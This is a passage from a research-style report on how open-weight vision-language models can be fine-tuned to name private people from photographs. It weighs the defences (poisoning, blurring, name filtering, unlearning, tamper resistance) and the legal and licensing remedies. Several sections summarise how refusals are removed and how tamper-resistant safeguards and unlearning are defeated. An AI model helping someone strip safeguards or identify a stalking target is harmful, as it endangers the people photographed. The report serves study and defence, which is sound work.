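A user can also change the model's knowledge by fine-tuning it. *DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, March 2026) examines what happens when someone fine-tunes an open vision-language model on photographs of a private individual.

The paper's threat model has three parties. The first is a person who posts everyday photographs on social media, with captions that mention friends, relatives, pets or a car. The second, who has a grievance against the first, collects the photographs, attaches the person's name and other private details, fine-tunes a model on them and makes the model available online. The third is an ordinary user who knows nothing about this. When that user uploads a new picture of the person and asks who it is, the model gives the name.

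The researchers built a set of photographs for seven situations, including people on their own, with their possessions, with a partner and with colleagues. Each situation has ten people, with about 25 images per person. The researchers trained the model on only some of these images, along with synthetic pictures of the same people, and kept others for testing.

The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. When asked only to describe a picture of one person, the fine-tuned model revealed the person's identity or a related detail in 94% of cases, so a user could learn who somebody was without asking. The rate was 95% with more pointed questions.

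Before any such training, the same model did no better than chance in the 2025 face verification benchmark, but it could still be trained to distinguish ten particular people. A released model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would recognise someone a user had trained it to identify.

The 94% figure may overstate how well the model recognised faces. Photographs of one person often share clothes, rooms and companions, so the model may have relied partly on those. Some of the pointed questions already contained the person's name, such as one asking what "Maya" was doing. The task was also much easier than picking one person out of a town, because each situation had only ten people.

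The study also doesn't test how often the model gives one of the learned names to a stranger. There is reason to expect that it would, because when Miao and colleagues heavily blurred images, the model tended to repeat what it had learned in fine-tuning regardless of what the picture showed. A model trained to recognise the nurse might name her when shown another woman in a similar tunic, and anyone who believed it would misidentify that woman.

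This kind of fine-tuning adds knowledge, and it might also remove refusals because every training example rewards the model for identifying the person in the picture. The experiment doesn't demonstrate this second effect, since LLaVA-1.5 refused few requests to begin with.

The attacker in this scenario needs the person's name and photographs before he starts, so he learns nothing new, but he gains a way to spread the information. He could do the same with a face-recognition network and a small database. Embeddings of 250 photographs take up about half a megabyte, at 512 numbers per photograph and four bytes per number, and the network would probably match faces more accurately than the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model conceals the information better, because its file contains no list of names or faces that a hosting site could find, and the people who download it may not know what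 it has learned.

This method would also be a laborious way to identify strangers in general. Covering a town of 100,000 people with 25 photographs each would require 2.5 million correctly named photographs. Anyone who had those could already use them for face search, without training a language model on them. The method is a more serious threat to one person with a determined enemy than to a large group of people.

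Miao and colleagues also propose a defence. Before posting a photograph, its owner makes barely visible changes that disrupt what a model learns from it. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model still revealed the person's identity or a related detail, by the share of photographs protected.

| Photographs protected | When asked to describe the picture | When asked a pointed question |
|---|---|---|
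| None | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 7.2% |

The defence works well only when it covers every photograph. With four-fifths protected, the model still succeeded at least half the time. Most people have old pictures online and friends who post new ones, so they could rarely protect every picture. An attacker can also clean the images first, which raised the success rate on fully protected photographs to as much as 31%. The researchers generated the protection separately for each model they tested, but someone posting pictures can't know which model an attacker will train.

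### Where the language model limits the result

When several tools work in sequence, the bottleneck is the step whose improvement would add the most correct identifications. Suppose a face search finds a page about the right person for 40 of 100 strangers, and a language model extracts the correct name from 36 of those pages. A perfect language model would raise the total from 36 to 40, while a face search that found the right page for 80 strangers would raise it to 72 with the same language model.

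An open model is more useful than face search when the picture contains a legible badge and the person has no photographs online. Face search finds no match in that case, so identification depends on whether the model can read the badge and answers rather than refuses. The table compares the tools on the main tasks.

| Task | Downloaded face network | PimEyes or Clearview AI | Open vision-language model | Is the language model the bottleneck? |
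|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two photographs | Yes, with few errors | Not needed | Yes, with many more errors | No, the face network does it better |
| Find a stranger among millions of faces | Only if the user has the photographs | Yes, if the person is in the collection | No collection, and far too slow | No, the collection is |
| Name a famous person | Only with a labelled collection | Usually leads to pages with the name | Sometimes, from memory | Only if the user has no other tool |
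| Recognise a private person whose named photographs the user holds | Yes | Not needed | After fine-tuning, with unknown errors on strangers | No, the face network is simpler |
| Read a badge, sign or caption | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless the user can read it unaided |
| Link records and summarise a person's life | No | Supplies links to pages | Yes, with a risk of mixing people up | Yes for speed, though a person can do it by hand |

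## Can weights be released that cannot identify people?

Since a refusal is easy to remove, a developer might try to release weights that can't identify people. This is realistic for naming people from memory, because the developer can keep the links between faces and names out of the training data or try to erase them from the model after training. It is much less realistic for comparing faces or reading a badge, which rely on abilities the model needs for other tasks.

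### Blurring faces before training

The largest public attempt to hide faces in training data is CommonPool, a web collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that *DataComp* (2023) introduced. Its curators ran a face detector over the images, and the download program blurs every face the detector found. If a model only ever saw an actor's name next to a blurred face, it could not identify him from his face in a clear photograph.

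The curators trained CLIP-style encoders on versions of the data with and without blurred faces and found similar performance on their tests. Blurring therefore seems to do little harm to general image recognition. It probably does more harm to tasks that need a clear view of a face, such as telling a blind user whether someone is smiling. A model that has seen few clear faces may also be worse at comparing them, a safeguard that most other ways of cleaning data would not provide.

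The audit *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* checked how many faces the blurring missed by running a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. The researchers looked through these and found real human faces in 854. Most of the rest were drawings. At that rate, the whole collection would contain between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces. The true number is probably higher, because Rekognition misses faces too.

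This large number is a small share of the images with faces. Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 images, so the original detector missed every face in roughly 4% to 5% of those 19,000. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, or about 20 by 20.

Whether that is good enough depends on how famous the person is. A nurse with two pictures online would probably have both blurred. If an actor appears in 1,000 captioned pictures, about 45 might be left unblurred. Hintersdorf and colleagues' models recognised most people from ten captioned pictures each. Those pictures were clearer and came from a far smaller collection, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that blurring could fail for the people models name most easily.

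Of the 854 images with missed faces, 52 also had a name in the caption or the picture. That suggests about 6.7 million such images in the full collection, although an estimate from 52 examples could easily be off by a quarter.

Anyone downloading CommonPool can also turn off face blurring, and the published file gives the position of every detected face, which makes faces easier to extract. The safeguard therefore depends on the developer who trains the model. If that developer uses blurred pictures, someone who later downloads the weights would have to find clear, named photographs and train on them to reverse that choice.

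Blurring faces leaves other clues to identity. *DataComp*'s documentation warns that celebrities and athletes may be recognisable from distinctive clothing and that captions probably contain names. A model could learn to name a footballer from his shirt and number without seeing his face. Models trained on the blurred pictures could still guess race and gender much better than chance, either from cues outside the face or from faces the detector missed.

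A newer approach edits the image instead of blurring it. Dinh and Jin (2026), in *Unsafe2Safe*, used image generators to alter the people in three standard image collections. Face similarity to the originals fell substantially, and models trained on the edited images were about as accurate as those trained on the originals. Edited images can still show realistic faces, so a model could learn to describe people, but it could also learn to compare them. Editing billions of images this way would also take far more computing than blurring them.

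### Taking out the names

A developer can remove names from the training data instead of blurring faces. In a study by Hintersdorf and colleagues, models almost never recognised actors whose names did not appear with their pictures in the training data. Removing names is the most direct way to prevent a model from naming people from memory, and it preserves the model's ability to interpret faces.

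But names also appear inside images, on film posters, conference badges and the strip of text under a television interview. In the CommonPool audit, an automatic detector scanned 12.8 million samples and flagged possible names in 1.3 million captions and in the text inside 3.3 million images. Many of these were false alarms, so neither figure is a count of real names. Still, a filter that checks only captions would clearly miss many names.

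A model trained without names couldn't identify public figures for people with ordinary reasons to ask. It couldn't tell a student that a photograph shows Alan Turing, or help an archivist label pictures of former ministers. A developer could keep the names of historical figures and remove those of living people, but would then need a reliable way to tell whom each name refers to.

None of this affects face comparison. A model trained without names could still read a name from a badge, or repeat one from a web page that a face search had found.

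### Safe-LLaVA cleans descriptions, not names

In *Safe-LLaVA*, Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025) removed descriptions of age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight from a widely used training set for open vision-language models. The original set has about 558,000 captioned images and 665,000 instruction examples, with more than 400,000 references to gender and 54,000 to age.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the data under three rules:

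- If a question asks about one of the five attributes, a standard refusal replaces the answer.
- If only the answer mentions an attribute, a neutral word replaces it, so "a young Asian man is reading a book" becomes "a person is reading a book".
- If neither mentions an attribute, the example stays as it was.

They then trained two existing designs, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, on the cleaned data. They also trained the same designs on the original data with the same settings, so any difference should come from the data.

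Their test, PRISM, has 2,200 pictures of people. Some of its questions ask directly for an attribute, some add an instruction not to refuse, and others only ask for a description of the picture. The table shows the larger model's results, as judged by a GPT model.

| Test | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a direct question about an attribute | 9.6% | 98.5% |
| Refused when told not to refuse | 7.1% | 96.3% |
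| Described the picture without mentioning any attribute | 6.3% | 91.6% |

The last row is the best argument for cleaning data instead of only training refusals, because a model that refuses direct questions can still reveal the same information in an ordinary description. According to the supplement to *Safe-LLaVA*, GPT-4o refused every direct question about the five attributes, but only 36% of its descriptions left out all five.

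Cleaning the training data did little harm to general performance. On five tests of image understanding, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on cleaned data scored between 0.7 points lower and 3.4 points higher than its counterpart. However, the researchers had removed questions related to people from these tests, and the model is most likely to do worse on those questions. For example, a blind user who asks who is in the waiting room would learn that there are three people, but not that one is an elderly woman and another is a child.

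PRISM doesn't test whether a model names people, and its rewriting rules don't cover names, so a caption that names an actor without mentioning his age or gender could pass through unchanged. A less detailed description might make contextual identification slightly harder, since "a woman in her sixties" narrows the possibilities more than "a person" does, but the model would still read a name badge.

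The cleaned models can probably also still judge age and gender. The larger one is based on LLaVA-v1.5, which starts with an image encoder and a language model that other developers had already trained on uncleaned data. Training on the cleaned examples came afterwards, and some of those examples teach a standard refusal, which further training could weaken like any other. *PrivMark* used about 9,000 pairs of original and cleaned answers from this dataset to find directions in a model's internal activity for neutral description and for refusal. These directions can be used to steer both behaviors, which suggests that they are partly habits in how the model answers.

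Kim and colleagues didn't retrain their finished models to see how fast the descriptions would come back. That experiment would be useful because a model that had never learned to judge age should need many more examples than one that had only learned not to mention it.

The cleaning was also imperfect. In a manual check of 500 examples, 146 contained one of the attributes and GPT-4o correctly fixed 132 of them. The other 14 are 2.8% of the sample, and if the same share held across the 665,000 instruction examples, about 19,000 would still describe somebody's age, gender or another of the attributes. GPT-4o also flagged 28 examples that contained none of the attributes. Names would probably be harder to clean, because the software has to distinguish a person called Paris or Ford from a city or a car.

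### Erasing a person after training

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training examples. It is appealing because European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a developer can't afford to retrain a large model from scratch after every request.

The FIUBench test in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* uses invented people, so the researchers know exactly what the model has learned. They paired 400 computer-generated faces with made-up names, addresses, health records and criminal histories, and wrote 20 questions and answers about each person. They fine-tuned two open models on all 400 people, then tried to make each model forget 20 of them and remember the other 380.

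They tried four methods. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the 20 people instead. Gradient difference does the same while also training normally on the others, so it minimises −L(forget) + L(keep). A third method raises the loss on the 20 people but penalises changes in the model's predictions about the rest. The fourth, preference optimisation, replaces the answers about the 20 people with refusals such as "I cannot answer that."

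The table shows results for a model with 3 billion weights. The first column of figures gives the share of key facts about the people the model was meant to forget that still appeared in its answers. The trace score comes from a statistical test for signs that the model has learned the material, and a lower score means fewer signs. Usefulness averages the model's scores on questions about the people it should still remember and on general image tests. The top row shows a model that the researchers never taught about the 20 people, which is equivalent to perfect unlearning.

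| Method | Key facts revealed | Trace score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught about them | 13.3% | 12.3 | 88.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.0% | 13.0 | 42.5 |
| Gradient difference | 18.9% | 12.6 | 61.6 |
| Penalty for other changes | 41.2% | 42.1 | 78.2 |
| Preference optimisation | 6.9% | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Gradient ascent came closest to real forgetting, but it halved the model's usefulness. It did worse on the larger model, Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion weights. That model revealed almost nothing about the people it was meant to forget, but it also scored zero on the general image tests, so gradient ascent had made it useless instead of removing only the information about those people.

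The model revealed the fewest facts after preference optimisation, getting only 6.9% of the key facts right. A model that had never learned about these people got 13.3% right by guessing, so 6.9% is too low to be explained by ignorance. The researchers concluded from the trace score of 64.2 that the private information was still in the model. However, their description could mean that they scored the model's own answers, in which case a well-rehearsed refusal would also score high. Even without the trace score, preference optimisation only trains a model to refuse.

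The refusals also seem to have spread from the 20 people to the remaining 380. An automatic grader gave the model's answers about those 380 a score of 34 out of 100, compared with 83 for the model that had never been taught about the 20. On general image tests, though, the model kept about 91% of its original performance.

A good trace score does not guarantee that the facts are gone from a model's weights. In one variation, the researchers applied gradient difference only to the connector, and the trace score fell to 12.6, about as low as for a model that had never learned the facts. But the language model's weights had not changed, so anything they held about the 20 people was still in the file.

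FIUBench uses rephrased questions to test whether the facts come back. It doesn't train the model further after unlearning, which is the test that matters most for open weights. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) takes a similar approach with 500 invented people, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists rephrasing as that benchmark's adversarial test. These results can show whether a model will answer ordinary users, but not whether the unlearning will last once other people have the weights.

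MLLMU-Bench also includes 153 real celebrities to test what the model retains, and a method scores lower if the model stops answering questions about them. *SIEVE* (2026), an unlearning method, uses the same set for the same purpose. This makes sense if the aim is to remove a few private people on request. But a developer who wanted a model that couldn't name anyone would want it to fail those questions, and the benchmark would count that as damage.

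Erasing everyone would be much harder than erasing 20 people. When the FIUBench researchers increased the number to 40, the methods based on gradient ascent still made the model forget them, but its usefulness fell to around 20%. With only four people, the methods struggled to make the model forget them. The model had also learned about these invented people recently, in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas a model learns about real celebrities from captions throughout its training.

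A developer may not know which examples the model learned about a person from. To simulate this, the researchers tried unlearning from a general description of each person instead of the exact questions and answers. The model kept more of its usefulness, scoring 73.5, but its trace score was 50.1.

Unlearning is designed to make a model forget who a person is while leaving it able to see them. FIUBench's researchers argue that the model should still describe the person's face, since the user can see it anyway. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) tests for this by pairing private facts the model should forget with questions about the same picture that it should still answer. Keeping these visual abilities protects legitimate uses, but it also means the model can still compare the face with another photograph or read the name printed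 beneath it.

### Training a model to resist changes

Another idea is to train a model so that later fine-tuning fails to restore what the developer removed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model to restore the unwanted ability, then adjusts the original so that such fine-tuning works less well.

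A developer can prepare for only some of the attacks that people will try, so a safeguard that passes the developer's own tests may still fail against others. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested this method and another, and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them.

Filtering the data before training has been harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as it took to defeat safeguards added after the main training, and their other abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, because filtering had removed the knowledge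 but not the ability to understand it.

Filtering will probably work less well for faces than for pathogens. Text about pathogens is fairly distinct, and most users never need it. Names and faces appear together in news, sport, history and family photographs, so a filter has to remove far more material and will damage more ordinary uses.

An attacker also needs to restore much less than in biology, where expertise consists of many connected facts, because a stalker may care about only one person. Miao and colleagues taught an open model to identify private individuals using only a small set of pictures of each. A filtered model would probably learn a new face almost as easily, since it would already be able to process faces and write names.

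Filtering would be more effective against someone who wanted to restore a model's ability to name thousands of celebrities, because they would need a large collection of correctly named photographs. They could already use that collection for face search.

Face comparison is even harder to filter out because models don't store it as a list of facts. Shahgir and colleagues improved one model's matching of unfamiliar faces by training it on abstract squiggles. So a developer could remove every named portrait and still release a model that gets better at comparing faces after training on something unrelated.

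The finding about information in the prompt applies most directly here. If a face search site supplies a page about the nurse, a model can read her name from it even if its training data never mentioned her. Filtering can't prevent this without making the model bad at reading web pages.

### What the person in the photograph can do

People can also try to protect their pictures before posting them. Miao and colleagues' defence against fine-tuning a model on a person's photographs, described earlier, is a form of data poisoning, which means altering training examples so that a model learns the wrong thing from them. It changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see.

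The method works on the list of numbers that a model's encoder and connector produce for a picture. It searches for small changes that make this list point in nearly the opposite direction from the original. Let c be the similarity between the two directions, where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite. In simplified form, the method minimises

exp(10c) − log((1 − c)/2 + ξ),

where ξ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. At the start c is close to 1, the first term is about 22,000, and it dominates. Once c falls below zero, the first term almost vanishes and the second keeps pushing the picture towards the opposite direction. Miao and colleagues repeat this adjustment 1,000 times for each picture, adding random blur, noise, cropping and resizing so that the protection survives some handling.

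When an attacker trains the model on the altered pictures, it learns to connect the person's name with the shifted numbers. A new, unaltered photograph of the same person produces different numbers, so the model fails to connect it with the name. As the earlier figures showed, this works well only if the person protects every picture.

Ordinary handling of a picture weakens the protection, some kinds more than others. The table shows how often the model revealed the person's identity after each change to a fully protected picture, when the user asked only for a description.

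| Change to the pictures | Identity revealed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Resizing | 3.3% |
| Covering part of the picture | 6.7% |
| JPEG compression, higher quality | 16.5% |
| Cropping | 18.9% |
| JPEG compression, lower quality | 24.4% |
| Stronger blur | 32.4% |

Compression matters most in practice because social media sites routinely compress uploaded pictures, which could remove some of the protection before an attacker does anything. Even the worst of these rates is far below the 94% for unprotected pictures, so the method would still make an attack less reliable.

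Altering pictures to protect them against fine-tuning does nothing about names that a model has already learned. The altered pictures look normal, so a model can presumably still read a badge in them. Miao and colleagues also didn't test face search sites or face-recognition networks, which use different encoders that the changes may not fool, so a person who protected all their pictures might remain just as easy to find on PimEyes.

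The protection interferes only modestly with legitimate use. For example, it would also disrupt a family's attempt to train a personal assistant to recognise relatives in new photographs. The person who took the pictures can use the unaltered originals, but relatives who have only the posted copies can't.

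## What do law and licences require once the weights are public?

A developer that can't technically prevent people from changing its model's weights can still use a licence to set conditions on how they are used. The law applies whatever the licence says. Both are easiest to enforce against organisations, which have addresses, customers and records. A private person running a copy at home is much harder to reach, and in Europe may not be breaking data protection law.

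### Which licences restrict identification

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids users to collect or infer private information about people, including their identity, unless they have a legal right to. It also forbids removing safety measures or enabling functions that Meta has disabled. The first rule adds little to the law, because it allows whatever the law allows. The second is stricter, since abliteration would break it even if the user never identified anyone. But it may protect few people from identification, because Llama 4 rarely refused in the MultiPriv tests, so users may not need to remove its safeguards.

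The policy also withholds the licence for Llama's image-reading models from people who live in the EU and companies based there. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an EU resident employed by a non-EU company may use these models for work but not for their own purposes. EU residents may still use another company's product that contains one of these models.

Google had similar rules for Gemma 3 and earlier models. Its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking people without their consent, inferring private information without legally required consent, and trying to bypass safety filters. Neither company's policy mentions faces or biometric data.

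Both companies have since released image-reading models without these rules. In April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and presented the change as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service". Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as designed for local use. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes a model to keep certain notices and mark changed files. It doesn't restrict how anyone uses the model, and it is irrevocable, so neither company could later add a ban on identification to copies already released.

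Meta's model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* strongly recommends that anyone who deploys the model add guardrails, but model cards are not legally binding (*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, 2024). Meta ran some of its safety tests with filters on prompts and answers, so those results don't show how safe the model is without them.

Alibaba's licences have varied by model size. For Qwen2.5-VL, the smallest model's licence barred commercial use, the middle model used Apache 2.0, and the largest model's licence limited commercial services to fewer than 100 million monthly users, according to Halfacree's *Qwen Promises AI Agent Capabilities From It Free-to-Use Qwen2.5-VL Vision Language Models*. Those limits protect Alibaba's business but do not protect people in photographs. Roboflow's catalogue of computer-vision models lists the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.6-27B under Apache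 2.0. The French developer Mistral used the same licence for Mistral Large 3, its image-reading model of December 2025.

| Model | Licence | Restricts identifying people? | Forbids removing safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Yes, unless the user has a legal right | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own | Yes, where the law requires consent | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No | No |
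| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | No | No |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.6-27B | Apache 2.0 | No | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | No | No |

The rules for Gemma 4 depend on how people access it. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, people who use the model through Google's API must follow the company's general terms. Those include Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans using biometrics without legally required consent. Someone who downloads the weights accepts only the Apache licence.

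### Enforcing a term against a private copy

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) binds anyone who uses the model, whether or not they click to accept. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. The user must also cover Meta's costs if a third party sues Meta over what the user did. California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes, which makes it slow and expensive to sue a hobbyist in another country.

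Meta would first have to discover the breach, and according to its FAQ, it can't see what users put into a downloaded model or what comes out. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover Gemma 3, reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google has no obvious way to reach a file on an offline computer. Even where developers could see what users did, they disclosed little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

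It is also unclear how far these licences bind someone who gets a modified copy from a stranger. Google requires anyone who passes on Gemma 3 to include its restrictions in an enforceable agreement, but if an uploader ignores this, the next user has no such agreement. Google could then try to rely on copyright, but courts have not settled whether it protects model weights, which a computer produces during training without a person writing them.

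### What a host has to do

A developer enforcing its licence often does best to complain to the site that distributes the modified model, because the site is public and responds to complaints. A version of Llama or Gemma 3 with its refusals suppressed breaks the original licence, so Meta or Google could ask for its removal. The developer of a model under Apache 2.0 could object only to missing notices. 10a Labs counted thousands of modified models on one large site, which evidently doesn't remove models just because they have been modified in this way.

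Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material that its users store if it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. Weakening a model's refusals isn't in itself illegal under EU law, so a notice asking a host to remove such a model would have to identify some other violation.

There is a stronger case for removing a model fine-tuned to recognise a particular private person, because the file itself may contain personal data. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace was responsible under data protection law for personal data in its users' advertisements and couldn't rely on the liability protection for hosts. Courts have not yet tested whether that reasoning extends to a site that stores model files.

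### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 9 bans processing biometric data to identify a person, with ten exceptions, including explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

A photograph counts as biometric data, and falls under the GDPR's Article 9 ban on biometric identification, only when someone processes it by technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified. An embedding from a face-recognition network clearly fits this description. A vision-language model is a harder case, because its internal numbers describe the whole scene and serve many purposes. A regulator could still argue that they become biometric data once somebody uses them to put a name to a face. If the model instead reads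 a nurse's name from her badge, the Article 9 ban probably doesn't apply, although the GDPR's ordinary rules still can.

Article 2 of the GDPR exempts "a purely personal or household activity" from the whole regulation. The Court of Justice interpreted a similar exemption in the GDPR's predecessor narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a Swedish church volunteer who described her colleagues on a public web page wasn't exempt, because anyone could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a Czech man who had put up a security camera after attacks on his home wasn't exempt either, because the camera also filmed the public street.

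Neither case involved somebody who photographs one stranger and keeps the result to himself. A holiday picture with passers-by in it has generally counted as personal. Identifying the passers-by goes further, and a court might decide that it is no longer purely personal, but the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on this.

Developers can't use the household exemption. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. A model that names an actor from his photograph would have difficulty meeting that standard. The board added that a company deploying someone else's model may have to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, which gives businesses a reason to avoid models of doubtful origin. Exempt private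 users have no such duty.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or security cameras. The ban took effect in February 2025 and covers supplying such systems for this purpose as well as using them. It applies more directly to services such as Clearview AI than to vision-language models. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban exclude collections of faces used only to train models, as long as nobody is identified. They don't settle what happens when a model trained on such a collection learns to name some of the people in it.

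The act's definition of biometric identification also fits these models poorly, because the definition involves comparing a person's biometric data with data stored in a database, and a model that names someone from what it learned in training doesn't do that. An app that matched passers-by against stored photographs would fit the definition, and the company selling it would probably be supplying a high-risk system, though the duties for those systems don't apply yet.

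Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission doesn't accept a licence as open source for this exemption if it restricts services above a certain number of users. Llama's licence requires separate permission for services with more than 700 million monthly users, so it probably doesn't qualify. None of these duties requires a developer to train a model to refuse identification requests, or to make refusals hard to remove.

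Someone who modifies a model can become a provider with duties of their own. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. A common estimate of training computing is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at 2.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens, enough for a few thousand short examples, takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the threshold. Abliteration usually needs even less. Because the threshold depends on the amount of computing rather than the effect of the change, people who suppress refusals will almost never reach it.

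### Illinois covers individuals too

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is stricter in that it applies to any "private entity", which it defines to include individuals, and has no exemption for personal use. Before obtaining a scan of someone's face geometry, a private entity must inform the person in writing and get a written release. Anyone whose rights are violated can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees. The state supreme court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. A 2024 amendment limits a person to one award when the same entity repeatedly scans them by the same method.

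The act excludes photographs, but federal courts have let people sue over face scans that companies made from photographs. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case over its photo-tagging feature. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the act covers a face scan only if it can identify someone. Facebook had created numerical signatures for the faces of people without accounts, and the plaintiff lost because the company couldn't identify anyone from those signatures.

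That reasoning could make liability depend on how famous the person is. A model that recognises an actor has derived something from his face that can identify him. If the model doesn't recognise a nurse, a court might find that it never obtained a biometric identifier, even though the user was trying to identify her.

### What legal action against Clearview AI achieved

Clearview AI, which searches faces in photographs scraped from the web, has faced more legal action over face recognition than almost any other company. The most effective case, brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, ended in a settlement in 2022. Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals across the United States. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, until 2027.

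A separate group of lawsuits sought compensation. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at an earlier valuation. They therefore benefit financially if the company grows. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected to the settlement, partly because it didn't stop Clearview from collecting faces.

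European regulators have fined Clearview heavily but collected little, if anything. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't shown that it had complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that European law doesn't apply to it. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

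Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and three years later the dispute was still about jurisdiction. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that British law could apply and sent the case back.

Regulators had more success with a Clearview user they could reach. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the service unlawfully, and ordered them to train their staff. The authority knew where to find the police and could investigate officers' use of the service. A person running an open model at home may leave no record that would lead regulators to them.

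### One photograph on a home computer

Suppose a man photographs a nurse at her bus stop, then asks a modified open-weight model on his home computer who she is. He tells nobody the answer.

In the EU, he is probably not liable under the GDPR if a court accepts that this is a purely personal activity, but that is untested. If a court rejected the exemption, he would be the controller and would need the nurse's explicit consent, or another exception, to use face recognition. The exception for public data would be hard to use, since a portrait on her clinic's website doesn't mean she has published her biometric data. She could then seek compensation, and a regulator could fine him. Spain's regulator has fined private individuals over home cameras that filmed the street. The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

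If a man uses the model to identify a woman and posts her name online, *Lindqvist* suggests that he loses the GDPR's household exemption. National stalking laws may apply if he follows her home, however he learned her name.

Illinois's biometric privacy act has no household exemption for him. If the model derived a scan of her face geometry that could identify her, he needed her written release. Without one, she could claim up to $5,000 plus legal fees, or more if her losses were greater. His best defences would be that the model's internal numbers aren't such a scan, or that the model read her badge and never used her face. Lawsuits under the act have overwhelmingly targeted companies, and whether it applies to a private person running a vision-language model at home is untested.

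The other parties in the chain are less directly involved in the identification. The table shows their likely legal position if the model contains no data about the nurse.

| Party | In the EU | In Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Person who modified and published the weights | Probably not liable: they didn't choose the search and changed too little to become a provider under the AI Act | Probably not liable: they never obtained her face data |
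| Hosting site | Probably not liable, unless the file is illegal and the site ignored a notice | Probably not liable, for the same reason |
| Developer | No duty to include a refusal, but answerable for how it obtained its training data | Probably not liable for this search; a claim over face scans made during training is untested |

If the man broke Llama's or Gemma 3's licence, that would do little for the nurse, because the licence is a contract between the developer and the user. She also couldn't use any of these laws until she found out what had happened. The man has no reason to tell her, and evidence would probably emerge only if the police or a court examined his computer over something else he did.

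## Do refusals in closed models still reduce risk?

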